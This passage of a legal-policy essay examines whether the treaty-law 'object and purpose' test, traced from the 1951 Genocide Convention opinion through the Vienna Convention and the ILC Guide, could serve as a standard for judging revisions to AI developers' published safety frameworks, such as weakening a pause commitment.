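# The treaty "object and purpose" test as a standard for voiding changes to AI developers' safety frameworks

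## What the test is and where it came from

The object and purpose test is a rule of treaty law. A state that joins a treaty may attach a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or modifies the legal effect of some provisions for that state. The test bars reservations that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, meaning what the treaty as a whole is essentially for. The rule is in Article 19(c) of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general law on how states make, interpret and end treaties.

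The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks from those models. The companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. A reviewer who wanted to void changes that gut a framework, but allow ordinary updates, would need a standard for telling the two apart, and the treaty test is one candidate.

### Reservations and Article 19

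A multilateral treaty is an agreement among three or more states, often open to every state. Negotiators agree on one text, and each government then decides whether to join. A state can join by signing and later ratifying, which means formally confirming that it accepts the treaty, or by acceding, which does the same in a single step. States that have joined are called the treaty's parties.

Governments often accept most of a treaty but object to an article or two, and a reservation lets them join anyway. Article 2(1)(d) of the Vienna Convention, which the Springer commentary chapter *Article 19* quotes in full, defines a reservation as "a unilateral statement, however phrased or named". A state makes it when signing, ratifying, accepting, approving or acceding to the treaty, in order to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions as they apply to it. A government that calls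 its statement a "declaration" has therefore still made a reservation if the statement is meant to reduce what the treaty requires of it.

Article IX of the Genocide Convention allows any party to a dispute about the treaty to bring it before the International Court of Justice. A state that makes a reservation to Article IX still accepts the duties to prevent and punish genocide, but other states cannot use that article to take it to court.

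Article 19 starts from freedom: a state may make a reservation unless one of three exceptions applies. Alain Pellet, a French international lawyer, prints the wording in his chapter of *The Vienna Conventions on the Law of Treaties*. In plain words, the exceptions are:

- (a) The treaty prohibits the reservation. The European human rights convention of 1950, for example, ruled out reservations "of a general character".
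- (b) The treaty permits only specified reservations, and this one is not among them. A 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes took this approach, and listed three kinds of dispute that a state could exclude.
- (c) The treaty does neither of these things, and the reservation is incompatible with its object and purpose.

The object and purpose test in Article 19(c) applies only when the treaty's own clauses leave open whether a reservation is allowed.

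### The dispute over the Genocide Convention

The test grew out of the Genocide Convention, which the UN General Assembly approved unanimously on 9 December 1948 with no article on reservations. By the end of 1950, eight states had put forward eighteen reservations between them, according to *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Guerrero, Sir Arnold McNair, Read, Hsu Mo* (1951). The reservations concerned the immunity of officials, trial in national courts, extradition, colonial territories and the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. All eight states had reserved on the Court's jurisdiction, and some other governments objected.

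Under the practice of the time, one party's objection was enough to keep a reserving state out of a treaty. The practice went back to 1925, when Austria attached a reservation to its signature of a convention on opium and drugs. The Council of the League of Nations referred the matter to a committee of lawyers, who reported that a reservation needed the acceptance of all the contracting parties. Without it, both the reservation and the signature were void. The Council adopted the report in June 1927 and told the League's Secretary-General to follow it, and the UN's Secretary-General later followed it too. The rule treated a treaty as a contract, whose terms one side cannot change alone. The states of the Pan-American Union had agreed on a looser system, in which a reserving state became a party despite objections, but the treaty did not apply between it and any state that refused the reservation.

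The choice of rule also determined whether a state with a contested reservation counted towards the twenty ratifications or accessions that the Genocide Convention needed to enter into force.

In November 1950 the General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question from a UN body rather than deciding a case between states. The Assembly asked three questions. First, can a state be a party while keeping a reservation that some parties object to and others do not? Second, if it can, what effect does the reservation have between that state and the parties that object, and between it and those that accept? Third, does an objection count if it comes from a state that has signed but not ratified, or from one that could join but has taken no step to do so?

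### The Court's compromise

On 28 May 1951, the International Court of Justice held by seven votes to five in *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* that a state that maintains a reservation despite objections from some parties can still be a party "if the reservation is compatible with the object and purpose of the Convention", but not otherwise. The majority also held that a signatory's objection takes legal effect only once the signatory ratifies, and that an objection from a state that has neither signed nor acceded has no legal effect.

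The majority began by accepting two principles. A treaty binds a state only with that state's consent, so a reservation cannot take effect against a state that has not agreed to it. A multilateral treaty is also the product of free agreement, so no party may frustrate its purpose by a unilateral decision. Lawyers had traditionally derived the unanimity rule from this second principle, but the majority declined to apply the rule to the Genocide Convention, largely because of how the treaty had come about. The General Assembly had settled the text through a series of majority votes, and outvoted governments might need reservations to join. Just before the treaty's adoption, some delegates had announced that their governments could sign or ratify it only with reservations. The majority concluded that the states had reached an understanding that some reservations were allowable, and it then had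 to decide which ones.

The judges reasoned from what the treaty was for. States gain no individual advantage from a convention against genocide and share only a common interest in its success, so it makes little sense to treat the text as a balance of concessions. The drafters had wanted as many states as possible to take part, and shutting one out over a minor reservation would narrow the treaty's reach and weaken its moral authority. But the judges found it even less conceivable that the drafters meant to sacrifice the treaty's object to "a vain desire to secure as many participants as possible". On this reasoning, a state may not make a reservation against anything essential to the treaty's object and purpose, and other states may not exclude it over a reservation that leaves those essentials intact.

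The test was a compromise between two positions that the majority rejected. The first was that sovereignty entitles a state to join a treaty with any reservation it chooses. The majority replied that this could lead to complete disregard of the treaty's purpose. The second was that international law already required every party to assent to a reservation. The majority found that objections had been too rare to produce such a rule, and it treated the League's 1927 decision as only the start of an administrative practice.

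The opinion has two limits that matter to anyone borrowing its test. The Court confined its replies to the Genocide Convention, and it answered in the abstract without ruling on any of the eighteen reservations, so it gave no worked example of the test. It did not say whether a reservation excluding Article IX would be compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. It left each state to assess that for itself.

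### The dissenters' complaint

Judge Alvarez wrote his own dissent. The other four dissenters, Vice-President Guerrero and Judges McNair, Read and Hsu Mo, wrote jointly, and their criticism bears most directly on any new use of the test.

The four dissenting judges argued partly from the law as it stood in 1951. They could find no decision or textbook that sorted a treaty's provisions by whether they belonged to its object and purpose, and they cited writers from 1926 onwards who supported the unanimity rule. They added that negotiators who want to allow reservations can write a clause saying which ones, and often do. The drafters of the Genocide Convention had discussed the subject and written no such clause. The dissenters took this as a sign that the drafters had relied on the unanimity rule.

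The practical part of the criticism has held up better. The four judges wrote that a new rule for settling disputes should be easy to apply and should produce final and consistent results, and they doubted that this one would do either. Everyone agreed that the treaty exists to suppress genocide, but the judges asked whether its purpose also includes the articles on extradition, national trials and the Court's jurisdiction. States had made their reservations to these enforcement articles, so the test could not resolve the dispute that had prompted the question unless it settled whether enforcement was part of the purpose.

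Guerrero and colleagues also objected that the test lacked finality because it relied on "subjective determination by individual States". Some governments could consider a state a party while others did not. A court could resolve the disagreement, but only if somebody brought a case, and all eight reserving states had made reservations to the article that gave the Court jurisdiction. The judges also asked what would happen if one of the first twenty ratifications carried a reservation that a court later found incompatible. It was unclear whether the treaty would cease to be in force or would never have been in force. The four judges would rather lose a party than admit it on its own terms against the wishes of states that had accepted every obligation.

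The majority conceded that the disadvantages of such divergence were "real", but answered that all parties had a common duty to judge by the same criterion. This is a weak answer because a shared criterion helps little when the parties don't agree on its content. Giving one body the power to decide would fix the lack of finality but not the vagueness of the criterion. That body would still have to decide whether an enforcement article is part of a treaty's object and purpose, and on this the majority offered only general pointers, such as the treaty's origins, its character and the relations between its provisions.

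### From one treaty to all of them

The dissenters also foresaw that the new rule would be hard to limit to a single convention, since other humanitarian treaties are similar. Some governments wanted the rule limited to that convention. According to a United Nations record, one delegate in the General Assembly's legal committee called a United States proposal on reservations "quite unprecedented" and stressed that the Court had refrained from generalising.

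The test still spread to other treaties. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that helps the General Assembly codify international law, spent years preparing a general convention on treaties. A conference of 110 nations then met in two sessions, in 1968 and 1969, according to the President's letter in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). The conference produced the Vienna Convention, which was concluded on 23 May 1969 and has been in force since 27 January 1980. Its Article 19(c) extends the test to every treaty whose own clauses do not settle which reservations are allowed. It also changed the test's role slightly, from deciding whether a reserving state was a party to the treaty, as in the Court's formal answer, to deciding whether the state may make the reservation at all.

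Pellet describes the Convention's rules on reservations as largely customary, which means that most of them bind even states that never joined the Convention. The International Law Commission's *Reservations to treaties* records that the Commission found these rules too general to guide states in practice when it returned to the subject in 1993. The Commission appointed Pellet to lead the work in 1994, and a year later it decided to write a guide and leave the Vienna articles unchanged. The project took him nearly 18 years and 16 reports, according to his own account, *The ILC Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*.

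The International Law Commission (2011) published the finished Guide to Practice with its commentaries, 630 pages in all. How much authority does it carry? In its introduction the International Law Commission describes the Guide as "by no means binding" and calls it a "toolbox" for practitioners, but individual guidelines vary a great deal in weight:

- Some repeat rules that nobody now disputes. Guideline 3.1, which reproduces Article 19, is one of these, and the Commission calls the bar on incompatible reservations a fundamental rule. Every state must respect such a rule, with or without the Guide.
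- Others fill gaps in the Vienna rules. The text in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) shows how. Guideline 1.1 repeats the definition of a reservation and then adds that it covers statements about the treaty as a whole "with respect to certain specific aspects".
- Others propose what the law ought to become, and a few merely recommend good practice, for instance that a state should give reasons for its reservation.

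The Commission declined to sort the guidelines formally into these groups because the range was too wide and the boundaries too imprecise. A lawyer who relies on a guideline therefore has to check the commentary for its legal basis. Outside treaty law, it does not matter whether a guideline is binding, and the Guide is useful mainly for its detail, including a definition of incompatibility that the Convention lacks.

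### Safety frameworks and the power to revise them

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

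Most frameworks make conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold, tests its models against that threshold, and commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it, requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and even during development for a model at the "Critical" level. Some frameworks also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment when the required safeguards are not in place. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve documents and for halting development in eight.

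All twelve also provide for their own revision. By late 2025 Anthropic's framework had reached version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. Revision makes sense because developers learn more about the risks and find better ways to test for them. A framework that nobody could amend would soon prescribe outdated tests.

A developer can rewrite or remove a commitment in its own safety framework without anyone else's agreement, unless the framework gives someone else a say. A commitment to pause places little burden on the developer until a model crosses the framework's threshold and the safeguards are not ready, which is also when the commercial reasons for rewriting the commitment are strongest. When a state makes a reservation to a treaty, other parties can object, but people outside the company who relied on its framework have no comparable standing.

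Changes to safety frameworks matter more now that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The provision that METR quotes lists topics the framework must address, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets the developer describe its own approach. If the developer can freely lower its own standard, it can stay compliant while promising the public less protection.

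The choice resembles the one the Court faced in 1951. A ban on all revisions would block even small changes, much as the unanimity rule threatened to exclude states over minor points. Complete freedom to revise would let a developer remove a framework's substance while keeping its title. A limit based on the framework's purpose would be a middle course. The Court's remark about common interests applies fairly well here, since a framework on catastrophic risk exists mainly to protect people other than its author.

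The argument that leniency widens participation applies less well to safety frameworks. Accepting a reservation brought another state into the treaty, but a framework has only one author, so accepting a revision adds no one. The closest equivalent is the worry that strict limits on revisions would discourage companies from making ambitious promises. A legal duty to publish a framework only partly addresses this worry, because a developer can meet that duty with a modest document.

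Searches of the literature turned up no published proposal to apply the treaty test to developers' frameworks, so the comparison is original analysis and rests on analogy alone. Article 19 governs states, and no AI company is a party to the Vienna Convention. Lawyers have moved the rules to a new kind of author once before. A second Vienna Convention, of 1986, applies them to international organisations with almost no change of wording, although Pellet shows that the negotiators argued at length over whether organisations should have the same freedom as states. Those organisations were joining treaties with other parties, however. A developer revising its own framework is not, and that difference affects each of the five questions a reviewer would have to answer:

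1. **What kind of change is it?** A state cannot avoid the test by renaming its reservation. A reviewer would likewise have to look past the word "update", which may cover a corrected footnote or a deleted promise.
2. **What is the document for?** The dissenters' question returns here in a new form. The purpose of a framework may be to limit severe risk in general, or it may include the particular commitment to stop.
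3. **Does the change defeat that purpose?** To answer, the reviewer compares the revision with a baseline version, meaning an earlier text of the same framework, and has to decide which earlier text is the right one.
4. **Who decides?** The 1951 opinion left this to each state. A framework has no other parties, so someone would have to appoint a reviewer or give an existing body the task.
5. **What follows if the change fails?** Under the 1951 opinion, a state that insisted on an incompatible reservation could not be a party to the treaty. Putting a developer outside its own framework would release it from its promises, so a reviewer would need a different remedy.

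## Deciding what kind of change a framework revision is

A state makes a reservation when it joins a treaty that others have also agreed to, whereas a developer revises its own framework after publishing it. Treaty law has separate rules for most of the ways a state can reduce its obligations after joining, and some of those rules fit a framework revision better than Article 19, which covers reservations.

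Suppose a framework contains a pause commitment, under which the developer will halt training if a model crosses a danger threshold before the required safeguards are ready. A year later, the developer changes "will halt" to "will consider halting".

### Clarifications and late reservations

A reviewer first has to decide whether a revision changes any commitment. The *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (Centre for International Law, 2011) distinguishes reservations from interpretative declarations, in which a state only specifies or clarifies what a treaty means. A statement's intended legal effect determines which it is, whatever the state calls it. A state may generally make or alter an interpretative declaration at any time.

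In the example, a footnote on how to count a training run spread over several data centres would be a clarification, while the switch to "will consider halting" removes a duty. Anthropic recorded "two minor updates" to the text of its framework in April 2026, but a reviewer would still have had to read them to decide what kind of change they were.

Substitutions are harder to classify. Under guideline 1.1.2, a state makes a reservation if it joins a treaty but proposes to meet an obligation by a different method, even one it considers equivalent. On that approach, a developer that replaces one safeguard with another has made a real change, even if it is confident that the new one works as well.

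Treaty law is strict about late reservations. Once a state has consented to a treaty, guideline 2.3 bars it from adding a reservation unless the treaty allows this or no other contracting state opposes it. States that stay silent are normally taken to have accepted the late addition only after twelve months have passed since they were notified. They then have another twelve months to object to the reservation itself. The guideline does not limit the grounds for opposing a late reservation, so a single state can block even one that is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

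The same rules apply when a state widens an existing reservation. If another contracting state opposes the wider version, the original reservation stands unchanged. Under Guideline 2.3.3, the state also cannot reach the same result by reinterpreting the original. But unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state may withdraw a reservation at any time without anyone's consent, because withdrawal increases its obligations.

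These rules match the timing of a framework revision much better than Article 19 does. They also show that the object and purpose test is fairly lenient, since it applies to states joining a treaty, whereas a state that wants to retreat later needs the others to acquiesce. But the rules depend on the other contracting states, and a framework has none. The developer would be free to make any revision if nobody held a veto in their place, and almost no revision would pass if every member of the public held one.

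The distinction between adding and removing obligations also applies to framework revisions. A revision that only adds to a developer's commitments needs no compatibility review. One example is the April 2026 change that let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at the company, request outside review of the company's risk reports. The twelve-month period for opposing a change suits frameworks poorly, because developers revise them too often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July, when a twelve-month period for opposing the first would still have had seven months left.

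### Amendment by agreement

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40's default procedure for multilateral treaties, every contracting state must receive notice of a proposal to amend the treaty for all the parties, and each may take part in deciding how to respond and in negotiating the new text. An amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to join it.

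Neither article protects the treaty's object and purpose. The parties can rewrite or drop the essentials if they all agree. In a 2010 commentary, the International Law Commission accepted that the parties could even unanimously admit a reservation that the treaty's purpose would otherwise rule out.

Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can change anything in a treaty if they all agree. That freedom is justified because the states that stand to lose from an amendment are the ones whose agreement it needs. A developer's best argument from treaty law is that, as its framework's only author, it is the only party and can change anything by its own decision. But the people the framework protects have no vote on it, so the developer would be claiming the freedom of Article 39 without the consent that justifies it.

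The procedure in Article 40 is still worth borrowing. A developer can announce a proposed revision and hear from the people it affects before adopting it. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, came with a small internal version of this. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*, a repost of the company's announcement, the board had to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. The board did not need the Trust's consent, and the consultation stayed inside the company.

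### Changes between some of the parties

Two or more parties may want to change a treaty only between themselves. If the treaty neither provides for nor prohibits the change, Article 41(1)(b) sets two conditions. The change must not affect the other parties' rights or the performance of their obligations. It also must not alter any provision that the parties cannot depart from without undermining "the effective execution of the object and purpose" of the whole treaty. The parties making the change must notify the others.

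The second condition, in Article 41(1)(b)(ii), uses object and purpose to limit changes that states make to a treaty after joining it, without every party's consent. In 2010, the International Law Commission connected this condition with the law on reservations. If one state's acceptance of another's incompatible reservation counted as an agreement between them, the two states would have modified the treaty in a way Article 41 forbids. Article 58 sets a similar limit on agreements to suspend provisions temporarily. Such a suspension is the nearest treaty equivalent to a developer lifting a commitment for one model release.

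Article 41 still requires at least two parties, and a developer acts alone, but the reason for the limit applies to a framework too. If two states may not agree to undo a treaty's essential provisions to the detriment of the other parties, a developer has no better claim to undo its framework's essential provisions to the detriment of the people it protects. The wording also focuses on the importance of the provision rather than the size of the edit, so changing one verb in a commitment to pause can matter more than rewriting ten pages on reporting.

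### Early acts, breach and withdrawal

Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty also covers a state that has consented to a treaty that is not yet in force, as long as entry into force is not unduly delayed. A pause commitment differs from these cases because it already applies, even though it requires nothing until a model crosses the threshold. A signatory can also end its duty under Article 18 by making clear that it will not join the treaty. If that rule applied to frameworks, a developer could free itself from a commitment simply by announcing the revision.

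Under Article 60, a breach is "material" if a state repudiates the treaty unlawfully or violates "a provision essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Other parties may then suspend the treaty or, by unanimous agreement, terminate it. This remedy suits a bargain in which each state performs because the others do. It would be useless against a developer, because ending the framework would release the developer from its own commitments. The drafters of the Convention saw a related danger and, in Article 60(5), exempted the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people from suspension and termination.

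A developer that rewrites a commitment avoids breaching it, because its later conduct complies with the new text. Article 60 therefore offers a useful cross-check. The reviewer can imagine that the developer kept the old text and did what the revision now permits. In the example, the developer would have clearly violated the old commitment by training past the threshold without safeguards. If that commitment was essential to the framework's purpose, the revision needs as much scrutiny as the breach would have received.

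A state can also leave a treaty. If the treaty has no clause on termination or withdrawal, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The state must give at least twelve months' notice. The object and purpose test does not apply, because a departing state does not claim to be keeping the treaty. Under Article 44(1), the state must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty or the parties allow otherwise.

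A developer that openly abandons its framework resembles a state withdrawing from a treaty. A developer that deletes only the pause commitment is attempting the partial exit that Article 44(1) rules out by default. It makes sense to restrict partial exit even if a developer is free to scrap the whole document, because a developer that drops only its main promise still gets credit for having a framework. After an open withdrawal, everyone knows the promises have ended. California's Senate Bill 53 also rules out full withdrawal for the large developers it covers.

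### France's promise to stop testing

All these treaty rules assume there are other parties. International law also recognises promises that a state makes alone. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Judgment)* (1974).

In May 1973 Australia asked the Court to declare that further French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific would be unlawful, and to order France not to hold them. France did not appear in the case, and it held two more series of tests after the Court issued an interim order against fallout on Australian territory.

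Then, between June and October 1974, French officials made several public statements. The President's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. A diplomatic note told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". In July the President said at a press conference that that summer's round would be the last. In October the defence minister said that France would hold no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had not added "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

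Australia's Attorney-General thought that the statements he had seen by September fell far short of an undertaking, because France was still reserving the right to test and Australia had no legal protection if France changed its mind. The Court read all the statements together and reached the opposite conclusion. A declaration binds a state if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound, and no other state has to accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. France had spoken to the whole world and had to assume that others might rely on its words. The Court added that the undertaking could not be read as implicitly relying on "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".

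The Court found by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object, because France had bound itself to do what Australia wanted. In *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues disputed this, questioning the majority's premise that Australia's sole aim was to end the tests. Australia had also asked for a ruling on whether the tests were lawful, and it never got one. Governments that accept a developer's promise in place of a rule run a similar risk, because they then depend on the promise lasting.

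Like the French statements, a safety framework has a single author, addresses the public at large, and needs nobody's acceptance. The International Law Commission later also concluded from the case that a series of statements can together bind a state even if none of them would have done so alone. This matters for developers that spread their commitments over policy documents, blog posts and interviews.

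### When an author may change its promise

In 2006 the Commission adopted ten Guiding Principles that set out the law on such promises. Under Principle 10, a state cannot arbitrarily revoke a declaration that has created legal obligations, and the commentary applies the same limit to amendments. The Commission had no doubt that states may withdraw or amend their declarations in some circumstances, so the rule leaves room for ordinary updates. Under the same principle, whether a change is arbitrary depends on the declaration's own terms on revocation, reliance on it and changed circumstances.

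Developers have a strong position on the first point because their frameworks generally provide for revision. The Court refused to imply an arbitrary power to reconsider, but a developer can point to an express power. The scope of that power depends on the wording. A clause requiring board approval specifies who may change the framework, but not how much they may change. If a clause let the developer alter any commitment at any time for any reason, a revision would be much harder to challenge, and readers should have given the promises less weight from the start.

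Reliance is difficult to prove. The commentary takes its standard from a 1984 judgment of the Court, which asked whether others had been led "detrimentally to change position or suffer some prejudice". A customer who chose a supplier because of its pause commitment, or a government that held back a regulation, might be able to show this. Most members of the public could not, because they have never acted on a framework, although they bear the risk it is meant to limit.

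For changed circumstances, the Commission points to the strict limits in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state also cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. A developer is likely to cite competitors or unexpectedly fast progress, but it is hard to call either unforeseen in this industry. Anthropic's version 3.0 has an appendix entitled "Commitments Related to Competitors". A developer that finds its threshold measures the wrong thing has a better reason to revise, but nothing in the outside world has changed. The Commission left its list of criteria open-ended, so a reviewer could still consider that reason.

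Principle 10 protects only declarations that bind their author, and many frameworks would not meet that condition. The author must intend to be bound. Under Principle 7, the terms must also be clear and specific, and any doubt about the scope of an obligation is resolved in favour of the narrower reading. In two 1986 cases, one between Nicaragua and the United States and the other between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court found no sign that the statements at issue were meant as legal undertakings.

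Anthropic introduced version 3.0 as "the voluntary framework we use", and in July 2026 it was still discussing the policy under the heading of voluntary commitments. The word "voluntary" does not quite settle whether the framework is binding, because a promise made voluntarily can still bind whoever made it. France also denied that any legal rule required it to stop testing, and the Court held that this did not affect the consequences of its promise. But a company that repeatedly calls its framework voluntary is producing evidence that it did not mean to take on legal duties. Vague wording adds to the difficulty, because once the developer in the example has promised only to "consider" halting, there is little left to enforce.

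### What the object and purpose test adds

The closest analogue to a safety framework is the binding unilateral declaration, because its author takes on a duty without a counterparty and can change it for good reason. The best treaty precedent for limiting the content of a revision is Article 41(1)(b)(ii). Article 19(c) is a weaker precedent than either, although most of the detailed guidance on what incompatibility means comes from it.

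Principle 10 mostly concerns why a promise was changed and how the change affects people who relied on it. The object and purpose test concerns what remains after the change, so the two can lead to different results. A developer might give long notice, consult widely and cite a real change in its circumstances, then delete its only commitment to stop. The revision would not be arbitrary, but it might still defeat the framework's purpose. Another developer might move a reporting deadline by a week for no reason, which would be arbitrary but harmless.

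The test also helps a reviewer interpret broad revision clauses. A power to revise a framework presupposes that there will still be a framework afterwards, so the reviewer can read the clause as not extending to the framework's essentials. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention supports this method for treaties, since it requires states to interpret a treaty in the light of its object and purpose. The support is weaker for unilateral declarations, because the Commission recommends starting with the text and Principle 7 resolves doubts in favour of the author's freedom. The argument fails if a clause expressly allows the developer to remove any commitment, including the central ones.

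Because the Commission's list is open-ended, a reviewer could treat compatibility with the framework's purpose as one more factor in deciding whether a revision is arbitrary. A separate test would be safer, because if the reviewer weighs everything together, a good enough excuse could outweigh the loss of the framework's central promise.

### Companies are not states

A developer could reply that it is not a state and that its framework is not law. This is correct under international law, for both the Vienna Convention and the Guiding Principles. Nobody could rely on Article 19(c) or Principle 10 alone to ask a court to void a framework revision. Without some further provision, a national court would start from its own country's law on contracts, advertising and company statements.

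The test therefore needs another source of authority. A developer could write the test into its framework, or a regulator could adopt it under a statute. The treaty rules would then be a model for the drafters, who could choose what to copy.

Reviewers should be careful about copying the rule that doubts about a commitment are resolved in favour of whoever made it. The International Court of Justice called for a restrictive interpretation when states limit their own freedom of action. This makes sense for states, which have no legislature above them and take on most of their duties by consent. A company already has to obey many laws it never agreed to, so it has a weaker claim to the benefit of every doubt. Some restraint is still sensible, because strict review might discourage ambitious promises.

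The Court's reason for holding France to its word applies more easily to AI developers. It relied on good faith and on the confidence that others place in public statements. People outside an AI company have to place similar confidence in its framework, since they can check very little of what happens inside. The Court also told Australia that it could return if the basis of the judgment were affected, and that France's withdrawal from the treaty Australia had invoked for jurisdiction would not by itself prevent this. For a developer's framework, a law, a contract or the framework itself would have to provide a similar way to reopen the matter.

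## Establishing what the document is for

A reviewer has to state a framework's purpose before judging whether a revision defeats it, and the way they state it will often decide the case. Treaty law lists materials to read but gives little instruction on how to weigh them.

### The materials and their order

Guideline 3.1.5.1 of the Guide to Practice, in the final text from the Centre for International Law, requires the interpreter to determine a treaty's object and purpose in good faith. The interpreter starts with the terms of the treaty in their context, "in particular the title and the preamble". They may then consider the preparatory work (the drafts and negotiating records), the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty and, where appropriate, what the parties did afterwards.

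The Commission's 2007 draft, printed with a commentary in a United Nations record, listed the sources in a slightly different order. The title was a secondary source, and the draft did not mention the preamble because a treaty's context already includes it. Later practice counted only if it was "agreed upon by the parties". In the final text, the Commission promoted the title, named the preamble and dropped the words about agreement. The Commission says that even its final commentaries carry less weight than the guidelines, so a reviewer should treat the 2007 commentary as background.

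It is useful background, though, because it describes what judges have done. The International Court of Justice has found a treaty's purpose in its title, its preamble, an opening article that set an objective for the rest, an article that showed the parties' main concern, the drafting records and the treaty's overall framework, using these separately and together. The commentary concludes that the Court forms a "general impression", in which subjectivity plays a considerable part. It also acknowledges that the method is partly circular, because Article 31 already requires interpreters to read a treaty in the light of its object and purpose.

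A safety framework has a rough equivalent for each of these materials:

- The terms are the thresholds, safeguards and promises, read together.
- The introduction or executive summary does the work of a preamble.
- Change logs and announcements are the nearest thing to preparatory work, unless the developer publishes its drafts.
- The circumstances include any outside promises the developer was trying to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) mentions two, the company's commitments to the White House in 2023 and the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024.
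- Later practice is what the developer has actually done under the framework.

Reviewers should be wary of treating a developer's later practice as evidence of its framework's purpose. The practice of a treaty's parties can show what all of them understand the treaty to be for, but a developer's practice is the conduct of one interested company. If a reviewer gave it full weight, the developer could narrow the framework's purpose just by neglecting the framework. Conduct that goes against the developer's immediate interests, such as delaying a release to finish its safeguards, is better evidence than a habit of applying the framework leniently.

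### The search for a definition

The list of materials doesn't define what the interpreter is looking for. In 2005 Pellet proposed defining a treaty's object and purpose as "the essential provisions of the treaty, which constitute its raison d'être", or reason for existing.

Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish member of the International Law Commission, argued against any definition. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 2858th meeting* (2005), he thought each attempt would replace one open-ended phrase with another, such as "essence", "mission" or "fundamental core". He saw the same weakness in the 1951 opinion, because it left each state to decide what the standard meant.

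Koskenniemi also doubted that most multilateral treaties have a single purpose. Some states joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for its rules on navigation, and others for its rules on maritime boundaries, seabed mining or technology transfer. When an environmental treaty funds developing countries' participation, environmental groups may see protection as its purpose, while those countries may see funding as its purpose. An interpreter who calls one of these provisions essential and another incidental upsets the states' bargain.

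He did accept two reasons for limiting reservations. A state should not opt out of a common undertaking, and it should not defeat another party's legitimate expectations by excluding the provision that led that party to join. Nobody joins a developer's framework, but a reviewer could similarly ask which promise gave people outside the company a reason to accept it in place of stricter rules. That question is easier to investigate than what the framework's "essence" is.

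In *Note on draft guideline 3.1.5*, Pellet (2006) conceded that his reference to a treaty's raison d'être was likely to replace "one enigma with another". He still thought a guide without a definition would fail the states it was meant to help, and he offered two new drafts. One defined object and purpose as the essential rules, rights and obligations indispensable to the treaty's "general architecture", and whose removal or modification could seriously disturb its balance. The other left the phrase undefined and described when a reservation would be incompatible with it.

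Pellet preferred the first draft, but the Commission followed the approach of the second. The final Guide defines incompatibility and lists the materials for determining a treaty's object and purpose, but it does not define the term, so a reviewer who borrows the test will find no formula for this step.

### One idea or two

French-speaking lawyers often distinguish a treaty's object from its purpose. The object is the rights and obligations the treaty creates, and the purpose is the result the parties want. Paula Escarameia, another member of the Commission, used this distinction in the 2005 debate and argued that a reservation contrary to either one should fail. Lawyers trained in the German and English traditions tend to treat the phrase as one idea.

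The evidence is mixed on whether "object and purpose" is one notion or two. Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, points out that the Court used the plural verbs "imply" and "limit" with the phrase in 1951. In 1988 it referred to "both the object and the purpose" of a treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, on material breach, has "object or purpose" where the other articles have "and". But Kritsiotis also cites Jan Klabbers, who concluded from the Convention's drafting records that the phrase clearly expresses a single notion.

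Whether "object" and "purpose" are separate ideas rarely seems to matter for treaties, since a treaty's content and aim usually go together, as Escarameia acknowledged. It matters more for a safety framework. A pause commitment is part of the framework's object because it is one of the duties the framework creates, while the framework's purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm. A developer may delete the commitment and argue that it now pursues the same purpose by better means. On Escarameia's view, the revision could fail the test because it changed the object, even if the purpose survived. A reviewer who treats "object and purpose" as one idea has to decide whether the duty to pause was part of what the framework was for or only a means to it.

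Treating "object and purpose" as a single idea is probably safer. If every change to a framework's content counted as a change to its object, almost any revision would fail the test. But the reviewer should still remember the distinction between the two terms, because a developer that describes its framework only by its aims has stated its purpose but not its object.

### A two-stage method

In 1998 Isabelle Buffard and Karl Zemanek proposed that an interpreter should first form a provisional view of a treaty's object and purpose from its title, its preamble and any articles that set out a programme, and then test that view against the rest of the text.

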